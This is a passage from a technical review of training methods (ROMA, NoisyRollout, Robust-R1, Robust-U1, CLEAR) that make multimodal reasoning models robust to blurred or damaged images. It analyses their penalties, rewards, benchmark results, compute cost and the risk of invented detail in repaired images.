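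The second penalty keeps value predictions steady when the image changes, so it does not apply to GRPO, which has no value network. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of samples as its baseline.

Dropping the value penalty hurt performance in DrAC's own setting. Raileanu and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of 16 games, tested them on levels from the full range, and set plain PPO's score to 100.

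| Training method | Average test score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 |
| PPO on altered screens, no penalties | 131.3 |
| Both penalties (DrAC) | 138.1 |
| Policy penalty only | 126.6 |
| Value penalty only | 115.4 |

The policy penalty, the half of DrAC that carries over to GRPO, kept about 70% of DrAC's gain over PPO when used alone and scored slightly below plain training on altered screens. The standard deviations over ten runs are around 9 to 11 points, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain. Still, the penalty alone did not clearly beat plain training on altered screens, which makes ROMA's additions more interesting than the penalty itself.

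The choice of alteration mattered more than either penalty. These scores use the best alteration for each game. When Raileanu and colleagues instead picked one at random for every update, the average test score fell to 103.4, barely above PPO's. ROMA compares three corrupted copies and trains on the one that disturbs the model most, though it doesn't search for the most useful corruption.

DrAC's games offer 15 actions, so the full KL divergence is a sum of 15 terms. For a language model, the sum would have more than 100,000 terms, one for each word or word fragment it can choose, at every step of an answer that may run to hundreds of steps. ROMA's penalty avoids most of that arithmetic by using only the word or fragment the model wrote at each step. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, made a similar compromise in a method that keeps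 answers steady when the wording of the prompt changes. They describe their word-by-word penalty as a practical surrogate, since they want to keep the final answer constant, not the sentences that lead to it.

### The reward-poisoning argument

In ROMA, reward poisoning means rewarding invented details that happen to lead to the right answer. If the model samples answers from an image too damaged to show the evidence, it invents what it cannot see, and some of these answers are right by chance. The checker rewards them, so training makes that kind of invention more probable. Liu, Yu and colleagues argue that such rollouts also destabilise training, so they never sample from a corrupted image. In most research on reinforcement learning, reward poisoning instead means a deliberate attack. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026), for example, analyses when an attacker who tampers with the rewards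 can steer what an algorithm learns.

*Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026) independently supports the first half of the argument, describing the same mechanism in visual mathematics. To study the effect, the researchers induce it, for instance by replacing every training image with a blank one.

How much a corrupted image contaminates the reward signal with lucky guesses depends heavily on the answer format. Suppose a model can read a blurred value in 20% of its rollouts and guesses in the rest. On a question with four options, a quarter of the guesses are correct, so 40% of the rollouts earn the reward, and half of those are guesses. If the question asks for the number itself and 2% of guesses are correct, 21.6% of the rollouts earn the reward, and only about 7% of those are guesses.

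NoisyRollout is the obvious test of the second half, because it does what ROMA warns against and still beats GRPO. Liu, Ni and colleagues varied how many of the 12 rollouts per question came from noisy images. The table shows average accuracy across their six tests, all of which use ordinary images.

| Rollouts from noisy images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 of 12 (plain GRPO) | 56.3% |
| 3 of 12 | 57.4% |
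| 6 of 12 | 58.5% |
| 9 of 12 | 57.9% |
| 12 of 12 | 57.8% |

Every mixture did better than GRPO, including the one with no clean rollouts. Liu, Ni and colleagues also found that the noisy half of the group contributed more than the clean half to the model's overall change during training, especially early on. If rewards from corrupted images were generally misleading, a model that learned mostly from them should have got worse.

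Stronger noise did break training abruptly. Raising the starting strength from 500 to 550 noise steps cut accuracy on the Geometry3K test questions from 54.9% to 39.6%, almost exactly the untrained model's score. Liu, Ni and colleagues attribute the drop to noisy rollouts that nearly all failed. The drop doesn't clearly support ROMA, because lucky guesses would have raised the rewards, and the free-form questions left little room for them.

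NoisyRollout also computes its updates on the clean image, so the closer comparison is GRPO that both samples from and updates on damaged images. Li and colleagues trained GRPO this way on heavily blurred diagrams and it did not collapse. The variant that Liu, Ni and colleagues abandoned did about as well as plain GRPO.

Reward poisoning is therefore real, and probably serious for multiple-choice questions about badly damaged images. But sampling from corrupted images is not necessarily harmful, at least when the noise is moderate and fades during the run. These experiments show only that training can tolerate corrupted rollouts, since none of them measured accuracy on corrupted images. A cleaner test would train two copies of the same model on the same corrupted images, one with multiple-choice questions and the other with free-form questions, and count how many rewarded rollouts in each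 run misdescribe the image.

ROMA's protection is partial because a model can misread a clean chart and still choose the right option. The mask counts that rollout as correct, so the penalty trains the model to repeat the misreading on the blurred copy.

### What the invariance penalty rewards

ROMA's penalty behaves less like a KL divergence than its form suggests. The analysis below is based on ROMA's formulas and is not a finding of Liu, Yu and colleagues.

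ROMA's penalty keeps only the term of the KL sum for the word the model wrote. The table compares the penalty on "0.85" with the true divergence between the two views when "0.85" and "0.65" are the only candidates.

| Probability of "0.85", clean image | Probability of "0.85", corrupted image | ROMA's penalty | True KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.365 | 0.226 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.243 | 0.311 |

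ROMA's penalty becomes negative whenever the corruption makes the written word more probable, so it rewards a difference between the views that a true KL divergence, which is never negative, would penalize. Negative penalties can also cancel positive ones when summed over an answer, which hides real differences. For example, one word with a penalty of 0.365 and two with −0.243 sum to −0.121, although the views differ on all three.

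The errors would average out over many sampled words if the penalty were just $\log p - \log q$. In the first row of the table, the model writes "0.85" nine times in ten, so the average would be 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 1.386 = 0.226, which is exactly the KL divergence. ROMA also multiplies by $p$, which weights each word by its probability a second time and raises the average to 0.315.

The extra factor also means that the penalty is no longer smallest when the two views agree. Before the mask is applied, the average of ROMA's penalty is smallest when the corrupted-image probabilities are proportional to the squares of the clean ones. If the model gives "0.85" a probability of 0.6 on the clean chart and a single alternative 0.4, the penalty is smallest when "0.85" has a probability of 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69 on the blurred one. Taken literally, the penalty therefore pushes the model in the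 wrong direction, towards being more certain when it sees less. The effect on a trained model may be small, because the penalty has a weight of 0.10 and the other terms also influence training.

The gradient shows most plainly what the penalty does. Because training holds $p$ fixed, only $\log q$ can change, and the gradient is

$$\nabla L_{\text{inv}} \propto -\sum_i m_i \sum_t p_{i,t}\,\nabla \log q_{i,t,k^*}$$

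This is the gradient of supervised learning. It raises the probability of each word of a correct answer, given the corrupted image, with more weight on words the model was sure of. It keeps doing so after the two views agree, because it does not depend on the gap between $p$ and $q$. The gap only determines which corrupted copy is used in training.

In effect, ROMA runs ordinary GRPO on clean images and adds some supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to give its own correct answers when shown the hardest of three corrupted copies. This is a sensible approach, but it carries a risk, since supervised fine-tuning on blurred diagrams lowered clean accuracy for Li and colleagues. ROMA's clean accuracy probably held up because it uses only the model's own fresh, correct answers and gives the fine-tuning term a low weight.

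The hazard is greatest when the corruption erases the evidence. The mask checks whether the model was right on the clean chart, but not whether the label is still legible on the blurred one. Choosing the most divergent copy makes this worse, because the copy with the erased label is usually the most divergent. If the model gives "0.85" probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.02 on the three copies, the penalties are 0.106, 0.365 and 3.43, and training uses the third copy, where the label is nearly illegible.

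The model can't learn to read a label that the corruption has erased, but over many charts it can learn which values are likely, and it will learn to state one of them as confidently as if the label were clear. Clean-image answers rarely mention that a label is illegible, so the penalty gives the model little practice in saying so and makes the confident wording more probable.

*SIVA-RL* (2026) addresses this problem. Like ROMA, it writes answers from the clean image and scores them again on an altered one, in this case an image with some patches swapped. Before that, a frozen copy of the model answers from both images, and training compares the rewards. If the reward barely drops, the alteration was harmless, and the model learns to keep its word probabilities steady. If the reward drops a lot, the alteration removed something the answer needed, and the model learns to let its probabilities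 change. This takes extra computation that ROMA avoids, because the frozen copy has to generate answers for both images.

Teacher forcing also has a limit, because in training the text before each word always comes from a model that saw the clean chart. Once the rollout contains "the label reads 0.85", the next several words are easy to predict from any copy of the chart. At test time the model reads the blurred chart itself, and if it misreads the label as 0.65, the rest of its reasoning starts from an error it never encountered in ROMA's training. Zhao and colleagues found that reasoning-tuned models cope badly with a false start to their own reasoning, so this gap could explain much of the accuracy that ROMA fails to recover.

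### How the extra policy-gradient term behaves

Raileanu and colleagues warned against the ratio that ROMA uses in its second term. The usual ratio starts at 1 because both of its probabilities come from the same image. When the numerator uses an altered image, the starting value depends on the alteration, and some alterations can make the ratio arbitrarily large. In several games, agents trained this way did worse than agents trained with plain PPO. DrAC therefore keeps altered images out of the main objective and uses them only in the penalties.

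The objection is weaker for a model that answers questions. A game agent can act only on the real screen, and Raileanu and colleagues point out that the game defines no rewards for altered screens. A written answer to a chart question, however, is right or wrong whichever copy of the chart the model saw. Importance sampling, which here weights clean-image answers by how probable they are on the corrupted image, is therefore a legitimate way to estimate the reward the model would earn on that image. ROMA also keeps the ordinary clean-image objective at full weight and adds the term with the unusual ratio at a tenth of that weight.

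The estimate is exact only when the ratio covers the whole answer. That ratio is a product over all the words, so if each of 300 words is 2% less probable on the corrupted image, it is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.002. ROMA uses a separate ratio for each word, as GRPO does. This avoids such extreme values, but it is a good approximation only when the ratios stay near 1, and a corruption that affects the model's predictions enough to matter moves some of them far from 1.

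The clip then affects right and wrong answers differently. If the corruption halves a word's probability, the ratio is 0.5, and a clip of 0.2 raises it to 0.8. For a right answer with an advantage of +1.29, the formula takes the minimum of 0.5 × 1.29 = 0.65 and 0.8 × 1.29 = 1.03. The minimum is the unclipped value, so the gradient raises the word's probability. For a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.77, the two values are −0.39 and −0.62. The minimum is the clipped value, which is constant, so the word gets no gradient.

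The table extends this to a word with a probability of 0.9 on the clean image. The pull is the factor by which the term multiplies the gradient of $\log q$, before the weight of 0.10 is applied.

| Probability on the corrupted image | Ratio | Pull in a right answer | Pull in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.89 | +1.15 | −0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | +0.86 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | +0.65 | 0 |
| 0.09 | 0.10 | +0.13 | 0 |

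For correct answers, the invariance penalty adds a pull of 0.9 in every row. Under moderate corruption, the two added terms therefore have nearly the same effect of making the words of correct answers more probable on the corrupted image. Under severe corruption, the policy-gradient term shrinks and the penalty supplies almost all of the pull.

Wrong answers affect the policy-gradient term only through words that the corruption leaves roughly as probable as before or makes more probable. When the ratio is above 1.2, a right answer gives no gradient and a wrong one lowers the word's probability. Discouraging wrong answers may be the term's most useful contribution, because the mask excludes them from the penalty. For example, if the model misread the clean chart and blur makes the same misreading more probable, the policy-gradient term discourages it.

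### Results on clean and corrupted images

Liu, Yu and colleagues trained the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL on about 30,000 samples and tested them on seven benchmarks of multimodal reasoning. They trained on four types of corruption and kept five others for testing only. The table gives ROMA's average accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter model and its lead, in points, over plain GRPO and over the model before this training.

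| Test images | ROMA accuracy | Lead over GRPO | Lead over the model before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68.7% | −0.2 | +1.9 |
| Seen corruptions | 61.6% | +2.4 | +2.7 |
| Unseen corruptions | 56.3% | +2.3 | +2.9 |

Plain GRPO lost most of its gain on corrupted images, while ROMA kept the full clean-image gain and added slightly to it. The ROMA-trained model also retained a larger share of its clean accuracy than the original model did, 89.7% against 88.2% on seen corruptions and 82.0% against 79.9% on unseen ones.

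Under ROMA, accuracy still falls by 7.1 points on seen corruptions and 12.4 on unseen ones. These drops are about a quarter and a sixth smaller, respectively, than under GRPO. On 1,000 badly damaged images, the ROMA model can be expected to answer about 24 more correctly than the GRPO model, but still get close to 400 wrong.

ROMA's lead is nearly the same on seen and unseen corruptions, which is the most encouraging part of the result. If ROMA had mainly taught the model to undo the four kinds of damage it trained on, the lead should have shrunk on the other five. The gain seems to come from something more general, perhaps from using surrounding clues when a detail is unclear. This evidence is weaker if the unseen types closely resemble the seen ones, since generalizing between two kinds of blur is much easier than generalizing between blur and warping.

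Liu, Yu and colleagues also ran three ablations, each retraining the model without part of the method, and its score fell by 1.6 to 2.2 points. These losses are large, since ROMA's total lead over GRPO on corrupted images is 2.3 or 2.4 points, and together they come to more than twice that lead. The parts therefore depend on one another, and an incomplete ROMA may be little better than GRPO. This agrees with the stated purpose of the extra policy-gradient term and the mask, which is to prevent harm from the penalty. It fits less well with the algebra, in which the two added terms largely overlap on right answers. Either the pressure on wrong answers matters more than its narrow range suggests, or the total weight on corrupted images matters more than which term supplies it.

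### Noise, cost and scope

The main gains are reported without error ranges, so their size has to be judged against the variation measured in other work. Across the four repeated runs of NoisyRollout and GRPO, average scores for the same method varied by 0.8 points at most. Tang and colleagues give uncertainties of 0.4 to 0.7 points for changes in Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on single benchmarks. By either standard, a lead of 2.3 points is probably real, and a clean-image loss of 0.2 points is indistinguishable from zero. The ablations that reduced accuracy least and most differ by only 0.6 points, which is too little to rank the parts of the method by importance.

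ROMA samples no extra answers, so it adds nothing to the slowest step of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates text one word at a time. It does have to score the finished answers again with the corrupted images. With eight rollouts and three corrupted copies per question, this takes 24 additional passes through the model, and the vision encoder has to process three more images. *Residual Visual Credit Optimization* (2026), which also uses corrupted images while training Qwen3-VL-8B, measured a 3.9% to 4.3% increase in training time over GRPO, depending on the corruption. ROMA's three copies could well add more than that, but they should still add much less time than sampling a second set of answers.

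Both test models belong to one family. Qwen and InternVL models handle image size differently, so any gain, particularly on low-resolution images, may not transfer to another family.

The corruptions are synthetic, and the results are averaged over them. An average lead of 2.4 points over four types could mean a similar gain on each, or a gain of nearly ten points on one and nothing on the rest, so it doesn't show how much ROMA would help someone who reads blurred receipts. Phone photos also tend to combine several kinds of damage, and Cheng and colleagues found that this can reduce accuracy by more than the sum of the separate losses. ROMA's penalty treats each corrupted copy separately and trains on only one of them.

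## Describing or restoring the damaged image: Robust-R1, Robust-U1 and CLEAR

ROMA trains a model to answer the same way whether or not the image is damaged. Three methods published in 2026 instead have the model explicitly describe or repair the damage before it answers. Robust-R1 has the model name the corruption and describe what it hides. Robust-U1 and CLEAR have the model generate a repaired version of the image and use it as extra evidence.

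Robust-U1 narrowed the accuracy drop by about a third and CLEAR by about a quarter. Robust-R1 made its model slightly more accurate on both clean and corrupted images, so the drop stayed about the same. The repaired images take seconds to generate and can contain details that were never in the scene.

### Robust-R1: naming the damage first

In *Robust-R1*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to write its output in a fixed order. Given a blurred chart, the model first lists each corruption with a strength between 0 and 1, such as motion blur at 0.6. It then states what the blur hides, reasons as if it could see the undamaged chart, draws a conclusion and gives its answer.

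The training data consist of 10,000 examples, with 1,000 more for validation, built from A-OKVQA, a set of questions about everyday photos. A program damages each photo with randomly chosen corruptions at random strengths, so the correct description of the damage is known. The 16 types follow four stages in the life of an image:

| Stage | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Taking the picture | Lens blur, lens flare, motion blur, dirty lens, colour saturation |
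| Transmission | Compression, displaced blocks, shifting, scan lines |
| Environment | Darkness, air turbulence, noise, colour diffusion |
| Post-processing | Sharpness change, graffiti, watermarks |

None of the 16 shrinks the image, so the method has no direct training for low resolution.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the text that the model learns to imitate. GPT-4o first described how the damage affects the picture, then wrote out the reasoning for the undamaged scene and a conclusion. It then rewrote the whole text to a length that depends on the total strength of the damage. GPT-4o had the correct answer while writing, so its reasoning can mention details that aren't visible in the damaged photo.

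A quarter of the training examples go to supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce these texts. The rest go to GRPO with two rewards. The vision encoder and projector stay frozen throughout. The first reward compares the corruptions the model lists with the true ones:

$$r_{\text{deg}} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left[\delta(\tau_i = \tau_j^*)\,(1 - |s_i - s_j^*|) - \delta(\tau_i \neq \tau_j^*)\right]$$

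Here $\tau_i$ and $s_i$ are the type and strength of the $i$-th corruption the model predicts, the starred symbols are the true values, and $\delta$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the model outputs "motion blur 0.6" and the true strength is 0.8, the reward is 0.8. A wrong type lowers the reward by 1.

Taken literally, the formula penalizes complete answers, because it compares every named corruption with every true one. If a photo has motion blur and noise and the model names both perfectly, the two matching pairs add 2 and the two mismatched pairs subtract 2, for a total of 0. With three corruptions, a perfect list scores 3 − 6 = −3, while an empty list scores 0. Tang and colleagues found that the reward reduced mistakes in naming corruption types and strengths, so their code probably counts mismatches differently.

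The second reward fits the length of the output to that of the reference text:

$$r_{\text{len}} = 1 - \frac{|\text{len}(Y) - \text{len}(Y^*)|}{\text{len}(Y^*)}$$

A 150-token output earns a reward of 0.75 when the reference is 200 tokens. An experiment with another model, Seed-1.5-VL, motivated this reward. That model needed longer reasoning to stay accurate as the damage increased. A short reference for a lightly damaged photo therefore saves time without much risk.

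Neither reward depends on whether the answer is correct, so a rollout that describes the blur correctly and has the right length gets the full reward even if it misreads 0.85 as 0.65. This avoids the problem ROMA calls reward poisoning, in which lucky guesses mislead the reinforcement learning, but nothing in this stage directly favours correct answers.

### Robust-R1's results

The main test is *R-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), whose 33 corruption types cover seven steps between the scene and the model: the environment, the camera, conversion to digital form, encoding, transmission, decoding and later enhancement. For the first two steps, the researchers changed the real lighting or camera settings instead of applying a filter. Corruption at these two steps made the models perform much worse.

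R-Bench has 1,485 questions, split evenly between multiple choice, short answers and captions, and each comes with a clean and a damaged image. Mild damage is visible to people, medium damage changes the picture noticeably without confusing them, and the strongest damage can mislead people too. A separate language model grades the short answers and captions from 0 to 1.

Li, Zhang and colleagues define two scores. Absolute robustness is the score on damaged images. Relative robustness also asks whether the model's output stays the same:

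$$R_r = \text{Score}(\text{truth}, \text{clean output}) \times \text{Score}(\text{clean output}, \text{damaged output})$$

The first factor prevents a model from scoring well by making the same mistake twice. The published Robust-R1 scores are absolute, so they cannot show a drop in performance.

Robust-R1 scored 50.2% overall, against 48.5% for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 48.9% after supervised fine-tuning alone. On multiple-choice questions, which don't need a grader to judge quality, its score works out to about 314 correct answers out of 495, compared with 300 before training. Three models trained to resist deliberate attacks scored between 18% and 37%, well below ordinary models, but they were also built on older base models.

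The table gives accuracy in percent on three general tests. Tang and colleagues added random corruptions to the test images at three intensities. MMMB is a multilingual test of general understanding, MMStar is limited to questions that require the image, and RealWorldQA covers everyday scenes.

| Test | Model | Clean | 25% | 50% | 100% | Drop, clean to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMB | Base model | 80.6 | 79.2 | 78.7 | 74.5 | 6.1 |
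| MMMB | Robust-R1 | 81.4 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 75.4 | 6.1 |
| MMStar | Base model | 54.7 | 52.9 | 51.9 | 48.7 | 6.1 |
| MMStar | Robust-R1 | 56.9 | 54.4 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 7.3 |
| RealWorldQA | Base model | 65.2 | 65.0 | 63.4 | 60.7 | 4.6 |
| RealWorldQA | Robust-R1 | 67.7 | 66.4 | 67.1 | 63.3 | 4.5 |

Robust-R1 beat its base model in every column, by an average of 1.8 points on clean images and 1.4 points on images degraded at full intensity. Its accuracy fell as much as the base model's on two tests and more on MMStar. These results don't support Tang and colleagues' claim that their model's accuracy falls markedly less than that of every baseline. Google's Gemma3-4B, one of those baselines, lost only 1.9 to 2.6 points, though from lower clean scores. On RealWorldQA, the version without reinforcement learning scored slightly higher than the full method at every intensity.

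The clearest benefit comes from the written reasoning. When Tang and colleagues trained on the same damaged photos without the reasoning texts, the R-Bench score fell to 44.7%, below the untrained model. Accuracy on the most damaged multiple-choice images fell from 57.3% to 47.6%. Training a small model to answer directly from damaged photos made it worse here, and making it write about the damage first prevented this. Removing either reward lowered scores by 1.1 to 1.4 points.

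### Robust-U1: repairing the image, then answering

*Robust-U1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to Robust-R1 by largely the same group, argues that describing a blurred label doesn't make it legible. In one example, Robust-R1 named JPEG compression and darkness, wrote that a vehicle's direction was not immediately clear, and then answered that the vehicle was driving straight ahead when it was turning left.

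Robust-U1 starts from BAGEL, an open model that can both read and generate images, and trains it in three stages. First, the model learns to repair images from 750,000 pairs taken from ImageNet-C. Training mixes a compressed code of the clean image, $Z_o$, with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$Z_o(t) = (1-t)\,Z_o + t\,\epsilon$$

The model receives this mixture and the damaged image, and must predict the noise. To repair a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes it in 50 steps, guided by the damaged image.

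The second stage applies Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators, to the damaged photos from the Robust-R1 dataset. The model generates several repairs of each photo and learns from how their rewards compare. One reward, SSIM, compares small patches of the repair and the original for brightness, contrast and structure. The other uses CLIP, a model that turns an image into a list of numbers describing its content. If $S$ is the similarity between the two lists, the reward is

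$$R_{\text{sem}} = e^{-\alpha(1 - S)}$$

with $\alpha = 5$, so a similarity of 0.9 earns 0.61. In the third stage, the model receives the damaged photo and its own repair together, and learns from the Robust-R1 reasoning texts to answer from both.

On R-Bench, Robust-U1 scored 74.0% and Robust-R1 50.2%, but BAGEL scored 57.7% before any of this training, so it is fairer to compare Robust-U1 with BAGEL than with Robust-R1. The table shows scores in percent, averaged over the three strengths of damage.

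| Task | Robust-R1 | BAGEL | Robust-U1 without the repaired image | Robust-U1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 63.4 | 65.2 | 69.3 | 71.5 |
| Short answers | 49.3 | 62.6 | 66.2 | 70.6 |
| Captions | 37.8 | 45.4 | 63.2 | 79.9 |
| Overall | 50.2 | 57.7 | 66.2 | 74.0 |

Captions account for about 70% of the gain over BAGEL, but their scores, graded by GPT-3.5-turbo, are the least reliable part. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' own tests, GPT-4o was the strongest of 20 models and scored about 41% on captions, so a much smaller model's 80% probably reflects different grading. When Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade Robust-U1's captions of the most damaged images, the score fell from 76% to 64%, but they did not regrade BAGEL's. On multiple choice, Robust-U1 answered 354 of 495 questions correctly and BAGEL 323, a solid but much smaller gain.

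The ablation without the repaired image is hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues attribute the 66.2% score in one place to the model reasoning without access to the repaired image, and in another to a model that learned to repair images but never trained on the reasoning texts. In a third comparison, with the repair step switched off, the model scored 56.1% on damaged images, slightly below BAGEL. The repaired image would add 8 points judging by the first score and 18 judging by the last. The larger difference may partly reflect that the model learned to answer from two images and then received one.

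The results on the general tests are easier to read:

| Test | Model | Clean | 25% | 50% | 100% | Drop, clean to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMB | BAGEL | 81.9 | 81.2 | 80.6 | 78.5 | 3.4 |
| MMMB | Robust-U1 | 84.8 | 84.1 | 83.5 | 83.2 | 1.6 |
| MMStar | BAGEL | 66.1 | 64.7 | 61.3 | 59.6 | 6.5 |
| MMStar | Robust-U1 | 67.2 | 65.8 | 64.9 | 63.9 | 3.3 |
| RealWorldQA | BAGEL | 68.8 | 65.8 | 67.8 | 63.1 | 5.6 |
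| RealWorldQA | Robust-U1 | 72.8 | 72.8 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 5.4 |

Robust-U1 gained an average of 2.7 points on clean images and 4.4 on images damaged at full intensity, so the average drop shrank from 5.2 to 3.4 points. Unlike Robust-R1, it made the model less sensitive to damage as well as more accurate, although the drop on RealWorldQA hardly changed. The gain on clean images comes mostly from training, since the repair step has little effect on them. On clean R-Bench images, the trained model scored 78.2% without the repair step and 78.7% with it.

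Larger improvements in the repaired images did not always bring larger improvements in the answers. The supervised stage raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, from 14.4 to 20.9 decibels, but raised the R-Bench score by only 2 points. Reinforcement learning then added 0.6 decibels to the ratio and 6.5 points to the score. Tang and colleagues conclude that this second stage aligns repairs with the task, but its rewards only compare the repaired image with the original and don't involve a question or an answer.

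### CLEAR: rewarding the image for the answer it leads to

*CLEAR* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from BAGEL, but rewards the generated image according to whether the model then answers correctly. In BAGEL, the generator produces a compressed code called a latent, a decoder turns it into pixels, and the vision encoder reads those pixels. Hao and colleagues argue that passing the image through these last two components, which are frozen, keeps the answer from influencing the generator. In CLEAR, the language model reads the latent directly, alongside the damaged image.

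The model first has to learn when to generate an image. Hao and colleagues applied the same 16 corruption types as Robust-R1 to images from a large training set, and asked BAGEL a question about each. Questions that BAGEL got right became examples of answering directly, and those it got wrong became examples of generating an image and then answering. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for both, and the model trained on about 24,000 examples, half of each kind.

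Reinforcement learning then works as follows for each question:

1. The model writes four rollouts. In each, it assesses the damaged image and either answers or emits a marker that starts the generator.
2. The generator removes noise in 30 steps, with a little randomness added at each step so that the four images differ. Training records every intermediate state.
3. The model reads the finished latent and answers. GPT-4.1-mini grades the answer from 0 to 1, and each rollout gets an advantage, as in ordinary GRPO.
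4. For the update, training picks one of the 30 steps at random and computes how probable the current model makes the move from state $x$ to the next state $x'$.

Because the added randomness is Gaussian, this probability has a simple form:

$$\log p_\theta(x' \mid x) = -\frac{\|x' - \mu_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma^2 \Delta t} + C$$

where $\mu_\theta$ is the next state the model predicts, $\sigma$ the amount of randomness, $\Delta t$ the size of the step and $C$ a constant. The ratio of the new probability to the old one takes the place of GRPO's word ratio, and training multiplies it by the advantage of the whole rollout. If the answer was better than the group's average, the generator learns to predict something closer to the step it took. If the answer was worse, it learns to move away from that step. Random variations that led to right answers therefore become more common. This image term has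 a weight of 0.3 next to the usual term for words.

An experiment with different weights shows that the image term accounts for most of the gain from reinforcement learning. Accuracy under hard corruption was 63.0% with supervised training alone, 63.5% after reinforcement learning on the words only, and 65.0% when the image term was added. When Hao and colleagues kept reinforcement learning but restored the intermediate pixel step, accuracy was 63.7%.

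The reward combines the grade (weight 0.75), a format check (0.10) and a score for the decision to generate an image (0.15). The decision score is +1 for a right answer after generating, −1 for a wrong answer without generating, and 0 otherwise. Hao and colleagues call the other cases neutral, but GRPO compares rollouts with one another. If all four rollouts are right and two of them generated an image, those two get a reward of 1.00 and the others get 0.85, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. On easy questions, the model therefore learns to prefer generating an unnecessary image to answering directly. The effect seems small in practice, since the trained model generated an image for only 5% of lightly damaged inputs.

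Hao and colleagues tested on MMD-Bench, which they built by applying the 16 corruption types at three severities to six existing tests. They prefer it to R-Bench, which they say lacks clean counterparts and severity levels, although Li, Zhang and colleagues included both in R-Bench's design. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Clean | Hard corruption | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
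| BAGEL | 66.9 | 59.6 | 7.3 |
| CLEAR, supervised stage only | 69.3 | 63.0 | 6.3 |
| CLEAR, full method | 70.3 | 65.0 | 5.3 |

The full method gained 3.4 points on clean images and 5.4 under hard corruption. It beat BAGEL on all 16 corruption types, with the largest gain on motion blur (7.2 points) and smaller gains on JPEG compression (4.9) and graffiti (3.6). A version of BAGEL that reasoned only in words scored 59.6% under hard corruption, the same as BAGEL itself, which is consistent with the argument that text about blur cannot replace the missing detail.

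All 16 corruption types in MMD-Bench also appeared in training, so it measures robustness to seen corruptions. The only outside test is R-Bench, where CLEAR scored 67.1% and BAGEL 61.6%, a similar gain, though many of R-Bench's corruption types resemble the training ones. Running a separate restoration program on the images before giving them to BAGEL raised its score to 65.1%, achieving about 60% of CLEAR's gain without retraining the model.

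The baseline is uncertain. In the Robust-U1 experiments, untrained BAGEL scored 68.8% on clean RealWorldQA images and 63.1% at full corruption. CLEAR's finished model scored only 61.4% and 61.1% on the same test. The two teams presumably used different prompts or settings, so a different prompt might change part of the measured gain, and Robust-U1 and CLEAR can't be ranked by comparing their tables.

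### The added time per answer

Robust-R1 only makes the model write more text, and the length reward keeps that text short for mild damage. Generating an image costs much more. On R-Bench, Tang and colleagues measured these times per question:

| System | Time | R-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no repair | 1.8 s | 62.0% |
| Repair only when the system detects damage | 24.6 s | 70.8% |
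| Robust-U1, always repairing | 55.0 s | 74.0% |

The 50 noise-removal steps take about 41 of the 55 seconds. Someone who sends mostly good photos would wait 30 times longer for repair that adds less than half a point on clean images. The detection step is the better choice for that person, and it still provides most of the gain on damaged images.

CLEAR is faster, partly because the model decides when to generate an image. It generated one for 5.2% of inputs at low severity, 12.2% at medium and 36.4% at high. Each image took 5.2 seconds on an Nvidia A100, and running the six tests took about two hours at low severity and three and a half at high. Cutting the generation steps from 30 to 10 reduced the time per image to 1.8 seconds but lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Raising them to 50 improved accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

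### Invented detail

A repaired image depends on the scene only through the damaged one. If $S$ is the scene, $C$ the corrupted image and $R$ the repair, a basic result of information theory, the data processing inequality, says that

$$I(S; R) \le I(S; C)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. No repair can reveal more about a particular chart than the damaged file still contains. It can help in two other ways. It can put surviving evidence into a form that the model reads more easily, and it can add general knowledge of what such scenes look like.

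General knowledge works well for a blurred bus, since buses look alike, but it is almost no help in telling whether a smudged label reads 0.85 or 0.65. An image generator will still draw one of the two numbers sharply.

Evidence from separate restoration programs fits this account. In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) restored damaged images before giving them to three models. On TextVQA, a test about text in photos, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 77.9% on clean images, 61.4% with motion blur and 70.3% after restoration, so restoration recovered about half the loss. With defocus blur, the model scored only 54% after restoration. An older model, LLaVA-1.6, showed the same pattern. The difference may arise because motion blur smears strokes in one direction and leaves some detail in the other, while defocus blur smears them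 in every direction. Some of Xing and colleagues' other results look faulty, including 0% for Qwen on every restored set of science questions with images, so the large losses they report on mathematics deserve little weight.

Invented content is a well-known problem in image restoration. *HalluGen* (2025) describes plausible but incorrect content as a fundamental failure of generative models, and a dangerous one in medical imaging and industrial inspection. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reports that one image generator often turned damaged pictures into clean, natural ones but rewrote their details. *Hallucination Score* (2025), a paper on enlarging small images, notes that a blurry result can be free of invented content and a sharp one full of it, so sharpness is a poor guide to whether a result can be trusted.

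Robust-U1 has the most safeguards of the three methods, because both of its rewards compare the repaired image with the original. But a wrong digit barely changes either reward. On a chart of 1,280 by 1,024 pixels, a digit of 8 by 12 pixels covers 0.007% of the area. SSIM averages over all patches, so replacing an 8 with a 6 would change the reward by well under a thousandth. CLIP encodes the whole chart as one vector, and two charts that differ in one digit have nearly the same vector.

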